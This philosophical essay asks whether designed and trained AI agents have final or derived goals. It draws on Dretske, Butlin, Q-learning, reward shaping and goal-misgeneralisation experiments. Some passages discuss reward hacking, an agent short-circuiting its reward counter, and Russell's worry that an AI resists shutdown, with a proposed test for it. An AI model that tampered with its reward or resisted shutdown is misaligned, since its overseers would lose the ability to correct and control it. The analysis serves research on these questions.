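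Kant's readers disagree about whether he thought organisms really have purposes. In *Teleology and the Organism*, Gambarotto and Nahas distinguish a heuristic approach, on which talk of purposes only helps biologists find mechanisms, from a naturalistic one, on which purposes are a legitimate part of science. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, defend the naturalistic approach and base purposes on autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces its own parts. Cuciniello (2025), in *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, argues that biologists who define organisms by their self-maintenance have made purpose a natural phenomenon, whereas Kant found a conflict between purpose and mechanism.

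In 1952 Hans Jonas used a similar contrast to argue against attributing purposes to machines. The founders of cybernetics hoped to explain purpose by feedback, in which a system monitors the effects of what it does and corrects its course. Jonas imagined a human pilot steering a torpedo with the purpose of hitting a target. If engineers replace the pilot with a device that steers by feedback, the torpedo still hits the target, but Jonas saw no reason to think the device has acquired the pilot's purpose. He thought feedback leaves out need. Nothing matters to the torpedo, but an animal has to keep taking in material from its surroundings or it will cease to exist, so what happens to it matters to it.

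Several recent writers apply this argument to AI. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces values to the difference between what helps an organism keep producing itself and what threatens it. Natural selection has given animals internal substitutes for selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry that might have killed it. Large language models don't produce themselves, and Heylighen thinks they get their goals from users' prompts. He grants that they absorb human values from their training text, but he doesn't think they have any drive of their own.

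*A Matter of Time* (2026) describes goal-directedness as a self-maintaining system's tendency to preserve the conditions of its own existence, and contrasts this with a target that a designer assigns to a machine. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), makers and users impose ends such as maximising reward on an AI system just as they impose a function on a bed. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a data centre's hardware only stops executing instructions when someone cuts the power, whereas an organism begins to decay when its metabolism stops. That paper argues from idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, but one can accept the contrast without accepting idealism.

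Organisms maintain themselves, and present-day computers don't. But a tree also maintains itself, and it has no goals in the sense used here because it has no beliefs. *A Matter of Time* states explicitly that the minimal goal-directedness it describes is not a mental purpose. Since self-maintenance isn't enough for having a goal in the ordinary sense, the argument against machines works only if self-maintenance is necessary for having one.

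It is hard to see why an agent would have to sustain itself to have goals. Ines's wish to see her friend does nothing to keep her alive, and some people knowingly die for their goals. A follower of Jonas can answer that these are still the goals of a living being, for whom things can go well or badly. That may be a good reason to think that only living things have interests, but it doesn't show that only living things can be disposed to pursue something by whatever means they believe will work. The argument would also no longer exclude all machines if engineers built a robot that could make all its own parts.

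Popa's argument in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* would apply even to such a robot. If scientists designed artificial organisms that could reproduce, she argues, the reason for their offspring would still lie in the scientists' project, perhaps because breeding them was cheaper than making each one from scratch. She accepts that AI systems can be minimal agents and set some goals for themselves, but she regards these goals as subgoals of goals that people set.

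Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. When the evidence is ambiguous, the software overestimates the risk that the user will harm himself. Popa argues that to make sense of this, we have to know not only how the software works but also that its designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. She concludes that when the software fails, responsibility lies with people such as its designers or the doctors who recommended it, and not with the software.

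The designers' purpose explains why the software errs on the side of caution, but it need not be the software's own goal. Similarly, people like sweetness because it signals calories, but those who buy diet drinks don't want the calories. Popa counts survival and reproduction as an animal's goals even if the animal can't represent them, so she identifies the goals of both animals and machines by their origins. If that is a mistake about animals, it is probably a mistake about machines too. Trained systems also sometimes pursue a goal that nobody specified, in which case their goal isn't part of any human goal.

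Her conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on the rest of her argument. If a farmer trains a dog to attack visitors, the farmer is to blame for the bites, even though the dog really wants to bite.

### Dretske's conditions and the image classifier

A thermostat has an internal state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating. It does this because an engineer connected the two, for the engineer's reasons. Fred Dretske thought that an animal's behaviour belongs to the animal in a way that the thermostat's doesn't, because the animal has learned it. On his account, an output of type B is an action if

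1. the system has internal states of some type R that are correlated with a feature of its environment, E
2. the system learns to produce B when it is in R
3. it learns this partly because R is correlated with E.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when there are red pellets in front of it. The bird pecks at some, finds that they taste good, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The state acquired this role by indicating red pellets, so Dretske says that the bird now thinks there are red pellets there, and that this thought governs what it does.

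Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should achieve what evolution or design can't. Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) gives a partial answer. Without a learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. A system that learns also has some independence from the information its designers started with. Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning, and inferred that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible. Butlin finds this strange, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn.

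Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns each category a probability for a given picture, and an algorithm then uses the correct label to adjust the network so that this label is more probable next time. Eventually some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to answer "panda". Training preserved the connection between the pattern and the answer because of that correlation, so AlexNet satisfies all three conditions. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has a function, but that doesn't make it an agent, since a heart has a function too.

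### How a reward gives value to earlier actions

AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture it receives next, and its training provides the right answer each time. In reinforcement learning, the system gets a reward instead of the right answer, and its action affects the situation it faces next. To do well, it has to learn which situations are worth getting into. Butlin proposes that this gives such systems goals.

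Singh and colleagues' simulated agents used a common method called Q-learning. It adjusts Q(s, a), the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow action a in situation s, in proportion to the temporal-difference error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action the system estimates to be best there. The discount factor γ, usually a little less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms are a new estimate of what the action was worth, based partly on where it led, and the third is the old estimate. If the error is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and the system raises Q(s, a).

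Suppose a warehouse robot can drop its parcel in a returns bin for a reward of 2, or call the lift for no reward and, once inside, deliver the parcel upstairs for a reward of 10. Each trip ends when the robot gets rid of the parcel. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the robot corrects half of each error, and all its estimates start at zero. The table shows what happens when it tries the lift.

| Trip | Error after calling the lift | New value of calling the lift | Error after delivering | New value of delivering |
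|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many trips | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

On the first trip the robot learns nothing about calling the lift, because it hasn't yet assigned any value to being in the lift. On the second trip the error after calling the lift is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of calling the lift rises by half of that, to 2.25. This is already more than the returns bin can ever be worth, although calling the lift has never directly brought a reward. In a longer series of actions, value would keep passing back from each action to the one before.

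The final values obey the same kind of equation as the model of means and ends in the regress argument, with the reward in place of underived value and the discount factor in place of the probability that the means will lead to the end. Calling the lift is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot has learned to value a means from the consequences of its own behaviour, without any designer needing to know that there was a lift.

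Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce some of its outputs by a process that is sensitive to how they affect later inputs and rewards. This excludes a robot programmed to follow an efficient route through a maze, because it hasn't learned the route. It also excludes a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change the choices it faces next. A trained system that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its past learning explains what it does.

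Butlin also excludes language models trained only to predict the next word of a text. When people use such a model, it adds each word to its own input, so planning ahead might be useful. But during training the text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model can't learn to choose one word for the sake of later ones. Developers can follow this training with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. If the reward depends on a whole answer or a whole task, earlier outputs can gain value from what they lead to, and Butlin's reason for excluding the model no longer applies. Heylighen's claim that language models get their goals from prompts doesn't obviously hold for a model trained this way either.

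A harder case is a system that learns to copy. Suppose engineers record what the warehouse robot does in every situation and train a second robot to do the same, giving it the right answer each time. Butlin says that the copy is not an agent, because its training didn't depend on the results of its actions. For the same reason, he denies that a swamp-made duplicate of a person would be an agent at first. The robot copy is as awkward for him as the duplicate was for Millikan, because if the two robots would behave alike in any situation, including new ones, the copy seems to have whatever goals the original has. In practice, a copy may cope only with situations like those in its training. If someone moves the lift and the copy keeps rolling up to a blank wall, it lacks the goal, but the reason is what it can't do now rather than its history.

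A robot that stores only Q-values may not have quite the goal we would expect either. It assigns a high value to calling the lift, but it doesn't represent that the lift leads upstairs. If deliveries stop bringing rewards, it will keep calling the lift until several fruitless trips have lowered that value, much as heavily trained rats keep pressing a lever. Butlin says his account isn't meant to separate habits from behaviour that is goal-directed in the psychologist's sense.

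Other learning systems represent the results of their actions. R-Max, for example, keeps one table of which situation follows each action and another of the reward in each situation. Before acting, it compares the possible sequences of actions over a fixed number of steps and picks the best. It would stop calling the lift as soon as its tables listed no reward for deliveries. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that use a model to search ahead in this way can act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the results of one's actions as the essential property of any agent, natural or artificial. This ability is close to having beliefs about means, and it is the best reason for saying that a designed system has a goal, whether or not its makers still want the same thing.

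### Whether the agent wants its reward

Computer scientists often describe a reinforcement learner's goal as getting as much reward as possible. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, propose that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising a reward signal over time. If so, a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning has only one final goal, which is to maximise a numerical reward, and it wants to deliver parcels only as a means to that.

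The temporal-difference rule doesn't settle this. We can read a stored value of 9 as the robot's belief that calling the lift will bring about 9 units of reward, or as a measure of how strongly the robot is disposed to call the lift. On the second reading, reward only explains how the robot acquired that disposition, and it relates to the robot's goals roughly as reproductive success relates to thirst.

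The two interpretations imply different behavior for an agent that can predict its own reward signal. Suppose a planning robot has never leaned against a certain wall, but discovers from a wiring diagram that doing so would short-circuit its reward counter and make it register 1,000. If the robot goes straight to the wall and neglects its parcels, it wants a high count. If it understands the diagram and still delivers parcels, it doesn't want a high count, or at least it wants deliveries more. The test requires a robot that hasn't tried the wall before, because the reward of 1,000 could have trained it to want to lean on walls. Many people would also choose what they want over the reward signal itself. Ines, for example, wouldn't exchange her trip for a drug that acted directly on her brain's reward system.

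On Schroeder's theory of desire, the robot wants whatever it represents in order to produce the learning signal. It wants parcels delivered if it calculates its reward from a representation of parcels delivered, or a high count if it represents the counter instead. So reward can be a goal, but it isn't one just because a system learns from it. The designer's choice of reward shapes the agent's goals, but those goals also depend on what the agent can represent and what happens to it.

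### Adopted and generated goals

Computer scientists who design multi-agent systems have had to decide which agents should only adopt other agents' goals. In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) count even a cup of coffee as an agent while the cup serves someone's goal of storing a drink, though they don't claim that the cup has a goal. A café waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea has to decide whether it still serves someone's goal, and so is still an agent, before he clears it away.

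An autonomous agent generates goals from its own motivations. Luck and d'Inverno describe a robot on a car production line with three motivations: achievement, which they define in terms of fitting tyres; hunger, which concerns its power supply; and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres, but it forms the goal of recharging when its battery runs low and the goal of pausing when it is close to overheating. Each motivation can vary in strength, and the robot chooses the available goals that best satisfy its motivations at the time. Another agent can make a cup serve a new goal just by using it, but it has to persuade an autonomous agent to adopt one. The robot will fetch a spanner for a colleague only if no other option would satisfy its motivations more.

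*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (1998) explains why its theory needs "non-derivative" motivations. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the series would never end. It ends with autonomous agents, whose goals come from their own motivations. The paper cites Aaron Sloman, who similarly distinguished derivative from non-derivative motivators.

This stops the regress by definition, but somebody still chose the motivations and decided that achievement would consist in fitting tyres. "Non-derivative" can therefore mean only that the robot doesn't hold the motivation for the sake of another one. That is enough to separate the robot's goals from the factory's. If the factory is about to close and its owners want to run the robot until it burns out, the robot will still pause to cool down. Previous owners may have given it a concern for its own parts because replacements were expensive,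 but the robot doesn't consider their price when it pauses.

### Whether installation makes a goal less one's own

Many people will still feel that a goal someone has deliberately put into an agent doesn't really belong to it. Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) contains a thought experiment that isolates this feeling. Diana is a goddess in a universe where earlier events determine all later ones. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out that if she assembles a zygote in exactly the right way and places it in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about by deliberating rationally, judging a certain action best and performing it.

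Mele uses the case in an argument about free will. The first premise is that Ernie isn't free or morally responsible, because of the way Diana made him. The second is that his origin doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person's in a deterministic universe. It follows that nobody in a deterministic universe is free or morally responsible. Mele doesn't commit himself to this conclusion, and most philosophers who reject it deny the first premise.

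We can ask about Ernie's goals instead of his freedom. Suppose chance had put together an identical zygote in Mary. The resulting man would have had the same thoughts, made the same choice for the same reasons and felt the same about it afterwards, because Diana's wishes affect Ernie only through the arrangement of atoms she chose. It is more plausible that both men have goals of their own than that only one does, since nothing in their lives after conception would differ. This counts against the view that a goal isn't one's own if a mind planned it. Diana's plan matters to other questions, such as how far she is to blame if the event is a murder.

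An earlier case of Mele's, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), suggests the opposite. Beth is an easygoing philosopher whose dean wants her to publish more. He hires brainwashers to give her the values of her colleague Ann, who loves to work all day. Beth wakes up with Ann's devotion to work and thoroughly approves of it, yet her new values don't seem to be hers. But Beth, unlike Ernie, already had values she could have used to assess the new ones, and the brainwashers removed them before she had the chance. A newly built robot has no earlier values to override, so the engineers who first train it are more like Diana than like the dean. If they later retrain a robot that already has settled goals, its case is more like Beth's.

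Frankfurt thought that neither history matters. In a 1971 paper he compared two drug addicts. One wants the drug but wishes he didn't, and the other is glad to want it. Both take the drug because they crave it, but only the second has made the craving his own, by endorsing it with a second-order desire (a desire about which desires to have). On this view, how he came to have either desire is irrelevant, so Beth's love of work is now her own.

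If a desire needs endorsement to be one's own, the endorsement may need endorsement too. The addict might, on reflection, disown his approval of his craving, which would require a third-order desire, and so on. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series without being arbitrary by committing himself "decisively" to a first-order desire, so that no further question arises. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, objects that nobody can simply decide that there are no more questions. Firm commitment does not resolve a question that is still open, and stopping because one is tired gives the last desire no special authority.

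In 1987 Frankfurt compared a person deciding whether to endorse a desire to someone checking a sum. The checker can reasonably stop after a second calculation agrees with the first if she expects further checks to agree too, so stopping needn't be arbitrary. But a sum has a right answer, so her expectation can be mistaken. If endorsing a desire only means being settled about it, further checks may have nothing to get right. The regress of endorsements is then harmless, but endorsement gives the desire no authority either, although it does show that the agent isn't divided against itself.

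Designers could also install this lack of division by giving a robot both the desire to deliver parcels and a desire to have that desire. The robot would then meet Frankfurt's condition at once, perhaps too easily, but human upbringing often works similarly. Parents who teach a child to value honesty usually also teach her to approve of honest people, including herself when she is honest. Genes may affect both how much someone enjoys company and how highly she thinks of sociable people. If a goal could not be one's own when both the desire and its endorsement came from outside, few people would have goals of their own.

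Most children acquire a variety of other concerns and the ability to use them to question what they were taught, but a robot might not. A girl who grows up valuing obedience may notice that it conflicts with her loyalty to a friend, and change her mind. This ability is part of the agent's present makeup, not its history, and a designer can include it or leave it out. But an agent can have goals without it, as a thirsty dog does when it wants to drink and neither endorses nor questions that desire.

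### What a designed agent's welfare depends on

On one theory of well-being, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Some defenders count only intrinsic desires. A goal that an engineer installed can be final, so this version of the theory doesn't rule out well-being for an agent just because it was designed. If designed agents could have only derived goals, this version would imply that nothing was ever good for them.

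Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, doubts that the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental desires settles which desires matter to welfare. If a father badly wants to see A's on his son's report card, getting his wish seems good for him even if he wants the grades only for what they lead to. Heathwood instead distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks that only desires involving genuine attraction matter to welfare. Quinn's man who turns on every radio has the disposition without the attraction, so he gains nothing when another radio comes on. A robot with a final goal of delivering parcels might also lack the attraction, and so gain nothing from delivering them.

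Many philosophers would say that the robot must also be able to feel. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin says that the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad is arguably sufficient, and possibly necessary, for having interests that matter morally. His initial idea is that such experiences represent things as good or bad. Heylighen denies that language models could have such experiences, because the models lack a vulnerable body. Jonas's argument about need is stronger here than as an argument against machines having goals at all, because it concerns whether anything can matter to the agent, not just what the agent pursues.

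If some designed agents have welfare, it matters whether designers wrong them by choosing their goals. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), Steve Petersen argues that it would be permissible to create people, artificial or organic, who by nature want to do work that others find unpleasant. Someone designed to love ironing gets what she wants by ironing, and she can't complain, as Beth can, that anyone took away her earlier values. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think that designers would still owe such beings self-respect and the freedom to explore other values. A person built never to wonder whether ironing was worth her time would still have her own desire to iron, but she couldn't discover that she would have liked something else more.

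## How to tell a final goal from a derived one

Someone who irons shirts all day may love ironing or may only want the wages, and we can't tell which by watching her iron. We could ask her, or see whether she still irons when nobody pays her. An animal can't answer, and a machine's answer may be unreliable, so we have to rely mostly on what they do and what we can learn about how they work.

### Two agents in a corridor

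In reinforcement learning, agents with different goals can behave identically. A clear example comes from reward shaping, which adds small rewards on the way to a distant one so that an agent learns faster. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions leave the agent's best policy unchanged.

Many additions to an agent's reward change which behaviour is best. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describes an agent that loses 1 for every step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip, and never needs the 100. Something similar happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding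 a simulated bicycle towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles around its starting point.

The safe additions work differently. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for every move from s to s′ we add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Whatever the agent gains by entering a state, it gives back on leaving. Over a long enough run the additions come to −Φ(s) for the state where the agent started, whichever route it takes, so they can't make one route better than another. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of addition is safe in every environment.

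Consider a corridor of three squares with an exit at the far end. The agent gets a reward of 1 for the last step, out of the exit, and nothing for anything else, and γ is 0.9. The third square is therefore worth 1, the second 0.9 and the first 0.81. If we use these values as the potentials and give the exit a potential of 0, the rewards become:

| Square | Step forward | Stay | Step back |
|---|---|---|---|
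| First | 0 | −0.081 | (wall) |
| Second | 0 | −0.09 | −0.171 |
| Third | 0 | −0.1 | −0.19 |

For example, stepping out of the exit now gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. On every square, stepping forward gives the highest immediate reward, so an agent can do perfectly well without looking further ahead.

A far-sighted agent wants only the original reward at the exit and plans three steps ahead to get it. A short-sighted agent wants whichever next step has the highest reward in the table and never considers what comes after. Both walk straight out of the corridor. An observer who saw them do it a thousand times would have no reason to think that walking forward was a means for the first and an end for the second.

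If a wall blocks the exit and both agents know it, they behave differently. The far-sighted agent has no reason to leave the first square, because nothing in the corridor leads to anything it wants. The short-sighted agent still prefers each step forward, so it walks to the third square. It stays there because the penalty is 0.1 for staying and 0.19 for going back.

The difference depends on how an agent plans as well as on what its designer rewards, so we need to know both to tell what the agent treats as an end. With the rewards in the table, an agent that plans ahead too has no reason to move once the exit has gone. If it stays on the first square, it loses 0.081 at every step, which comes to 0.81 after discounting. If it walks to the third square and waits there, it loses nothing at first and then 0.1 at every step, which also comes to 0.81 after discounting.

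It can even be impossible to tell a reward from an expectation. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives the added rewards with one that instead starts with its estimate of each action's value raised by Φ(s). If the two have the same experiences, their estimates always change by the same amount. Suppose the exit is still open but no longer brings a reward, and each learner corrects half of any error. The first time the reward is missing, the first learner's estimate for the last step falls from 0 to −0.5 and the second's falls from 1 to 0.5. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates in a given state, so under these rules the two learners are always equally likely to take any given action. The designer gave one something like a liking for certain squares and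 the other something like optimism about them, but no record of their behaviour would show which learner had which.

### Goals and ways of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They represent an agent as a reward function R, which stands for what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. We observe only the policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

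Ines saves for her flight, books it and goes to Lisbon. Perhaps she wants to see her friend and plans sensibly. The same behaviour also fits an Ines who wants nothing and simply does these things, or one who never looks ahead and wants to do each of them only at the moment she does it. It also fits an Ines who wants never to see her friend and always chooses the plan that serves her wishes worst.

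Watching Ines in more situations would help if we could assume that she plans well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) explains in general terms why fewer reward functions remain possible when researchers combine an agent's behaviour across several tasks. But more observation wouldn't rule out the backwards Ines. If her friend moved to Toronto, she would start saving for a ticket there, just as the sensible Ines would.

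Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, these odd alternatives are among the simplest explanations, so we can't reject them as too complicated. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and adding "and she wants nothing" or "and she wants to do each of these things" to a full description of the behaviour takes only a few more instructions. Similarly, the description of the backwards Ines differs from that of the sensible one by little more than two minus signs.

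A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify how and when she reasons badly. For instance, it would have to say how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for a box of chocolates, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is longer by pointing to the variety of human biases, but they don't claim to prove it.

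Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is imperfect, since what Ines wants is a matter of fact. Their result is that this fact doesn't follow from her behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. People still often agree about one another's goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions. One is presumably that people usually choose means they believe will work. With that assumption, we can dismiss the backwards Ines and use the corridor test to tell the far-sighted agent from the short-sighted one.

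Even if we assume that an agent acts on a model of the world, some uncertainty remains about what it will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make this assumption in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* and derive bounds on what the agent might do there.

### Mistaking means for ends

An observer who misunderstands how an agent plans may mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she prefers their taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy.

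Engineers often teach a system what people want by showing them pairs of short clips of behaviour and asking which they prefer. The usual method fits a reward function to the answers, assuming that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. But people also care about how a clip ends. A chess player may prefer the clip that ends in the stronger position, even if neither contains a win. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single move and people judge this way, with enough comparisons the method recovers the value of each state instead of its reward.

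In the corridor, the method would assign rewards of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 to the three squares, and an agent that planned for these rewards would go to the third square and never leave. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, and leaving would end those rewards. Reward shaping avoids this because it rewards the agent only for changing squares.

A small mistake in the rewards can make an agent choose badly. In a simplified version of Marklund and colleagues' main example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, with a 1% chance of moving on at each step. It then passes through an unpleasant state with a reward of −1, reaches the goal, with a reward of 20, and starts again. An agent that never stays in the unpleasant state earns about 0.19 per step on average. Suppose someone mistakenly gives that state a reward of 1 because people are glad to see the agent get there. Staying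 there now appears to be worth 1 per step, and continuing the cycle only about 0.21. The agent therefore stays and actually loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

This has happened in practice. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used reward functions learned from people to train agents to play Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

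### Whether there is a fact to find

Perhaps some of this uncertainty would remain even if we knew everything there is to know about the agent. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, discusses how to play against a chess computer. We could in principle predict its moves from its physics or its program, but either method would be hopelessly slow. It works better to assume that the computer has certain goals and information, and work out the most reasonable move. Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can predict in this way. He doesn't claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires, and he thinks it is a mistake to keep worrying about whether it does. He considers treating it as though it had them a practical decision that isn't right or wrong in itself.

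Dennett also stresses that we attribute beliefs and desires together. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese. If it went to the cat, we might conclude that it hadn't noticed the cat or wasn't afraid of cats, and we would try such explanations before deciding that it was irrational.

On Dennett's view, we can still distinguish some final goals from derived ones. Someone may predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to capture queens for their own sake, or that it wants to capture them in order to win. These suppositions usually predict the same move, but they differ when capturing the queen would lose the game. Dennett's view would give us no way to choose between two descriptions only if they made the same predictions in every possible situation.

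Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, is more dismissive in the "Intentions" section of *The Society of Mind* (1986). He describes Builder, a simple system that stacks blocks into a tower and rebuilds it whenever someone knocks it down. Minsky says it is futile to ask whether Builder "really" wants a tower or only seems to, because the distinction exists only in the observer's mind. Even a rolling ball seems to try to get round obstacles, and we can predict its path perfectly by describing it as having the goal of reducing its own energy.

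But Minsky also says that a system with a goal must not only persist but also contain something like an image or description of the desired state. Whether Builder contains a description of a tower doesn't depend on the observer. An engineer could look for one and, if it was there, change it to a description of a wall and see what Builder then built.

The same reply applies to final and derived goals. The far-sighted agent in the corridor has to represent the exit, because it works out each step from there, while the short-sighted agent needs only its table of rewards. Deleting the exit from the first agent's model of the corridor would change its choice of steps, but the second agent has no representation of the exit to delete. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof leaves out this evidence because it is based only on an agent's behaviour, not its internal workings. A backwards planner would have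 to carry out different calculations from a sensible one, even if they always led to the same action.

Inspecting an agent's internal state won't always show whether a goal is final or derived. Suppose a third agent has learned by trial and error that the first square is worth 0.81 and, like the robot that learned to call the lift, has no record of why. Nothing in its present state shows whether 0.81 is the value of a means or of an end. There may be no fact about whether the agent now wants to be on that square for its own sake.

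### Cutting the link

If an agent distinguishes means from ends, we can test whether one of its goals depends on another. We give the agent good evidence that achieving the first goal no longer leads to the second, change as little else as possible, and see whether it still pursues the first.

Suppose the flight to Lisbon is worth 11 to Ines. In the model used earlier for the regress argument, 9 of this comes from seeing her friend, and the other 2 is underived value, because she likes flying. When she learns that her friend has left Lisbon, the flight should be worth only 2 to her. If she would now pay a little for the flight but not the full fare, we have learned how much of its value depended on her friend.

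The result means little unless Ines has changed her mind about where her friend lives. If she thinks the news is a joke, she will go on saving, and we might wrongly conclude that she wants to go to Lisbon for its own sake. We need some other sign that she believes the news, such as looking up the price of a ticket to Toronto. The same applies to the agents in the corridor, since a far-sighted agent that doesn't know about the wall will walk to the third square just as the short-sighted one does.

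An agent that carries on as before may be acting out of habit, as can happen in outcome-devaluation experiments, rather than pursuing the means as a goal.

The test is better at showing that a goal is derived than at showing that it is final. If Ines loses all interest in Lisbon, her interest depended on her friend. If she still wants to go, she may want to be in Lisbon for its own sake, or she may have another purpose that the test didn't cover, such as visiting a museum. As with Kate and surgery, each further test rules out only one such purpose. These tests also wouldn't show whether her goal depends on a belief that what she wants is good, because they change only her beliefs about means.

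We can also test whether a goal is derived by leaving its link to a further end intact and guaranteeing that end. Researchers have long worried that an AI system might resist being switched off because, in Stuart Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Marklund and colleagues describe another possible cause. If users want the system to shut down eventually, a badly learned reward function may reward each step towards shutting down, and the system will stay on to collect more reward. To find out whether a robot resists only for the sake of the coffee, we could make sure that someone else will bring the coffee even if the robot is switched off. If the robot knows this and still resists, it either has some other reason or wants to stay on as an end in itself.

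### Coins, keys and chests

Some early experiments on trained agents used a similar method, separating things that had always gone together in training. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. They called this "goal misgeneralisation", because the agent was still good at the game but pursued the wrong goal. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and also trained an agent with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level. This agent then collected coins wherever they were.

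The experiment shows which of two goals the first agent had, but not whether that goal was final. As far as we know, the agent never wanted the coin and so never treated the end of the level as a way to get it.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), bears more directly on the question. They put an agent in a maze with keys and chests and rewarded it for every chest it opened, each of which needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it even tried to collect the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which showed the ones it already had.

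The agent went after surplus keys even though they led to nothing, as it would if it wanted keys for their own sake. But we don't know that it had any belief about what keys were for. It had never met a surplus key before, so it may simply have learned that keys are worth reaching. Its pursuit of the display suggests that the sight of a key was enough to attract it. This is evidence that the agent's interest in keys didn't depend on a belief about chests, but not that keys had once been a means for it and then became an end.

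The ratio of keys to chests also affects how easily a test can tell a final goal from a derived one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same kind of maze to compare an agent that values only chests with one that also values keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the second agent collects keys a little too early but still opens chests, so the two are hard to tell apart. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the second agent makes long detours for keys it can't use.

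### Testing intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues, whose definition of intention relies on an agent's beliefs and utilities, also propose a version that doesn't require an observer to know either. Let M be the situation and Γ(M) the policy the agent adopts in it. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with the outcome fixed)

Under this definition, an agent was acting to bring about an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is certain to happen anyway. As in the original definition, the outcome may belong to a larger set, but the set must contain nothing unnecessary. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the original for an agent that always does what is best for it, however the situation changes, and that changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

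Ward and colleagues apply the test to the CoinRun agents without running new experiments. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the first agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for running there. The agent trained with scattered coins stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. In principle, one should check every combination of outcomes that includes getting the coin, but Ward and colleagues say this isn't feasible.

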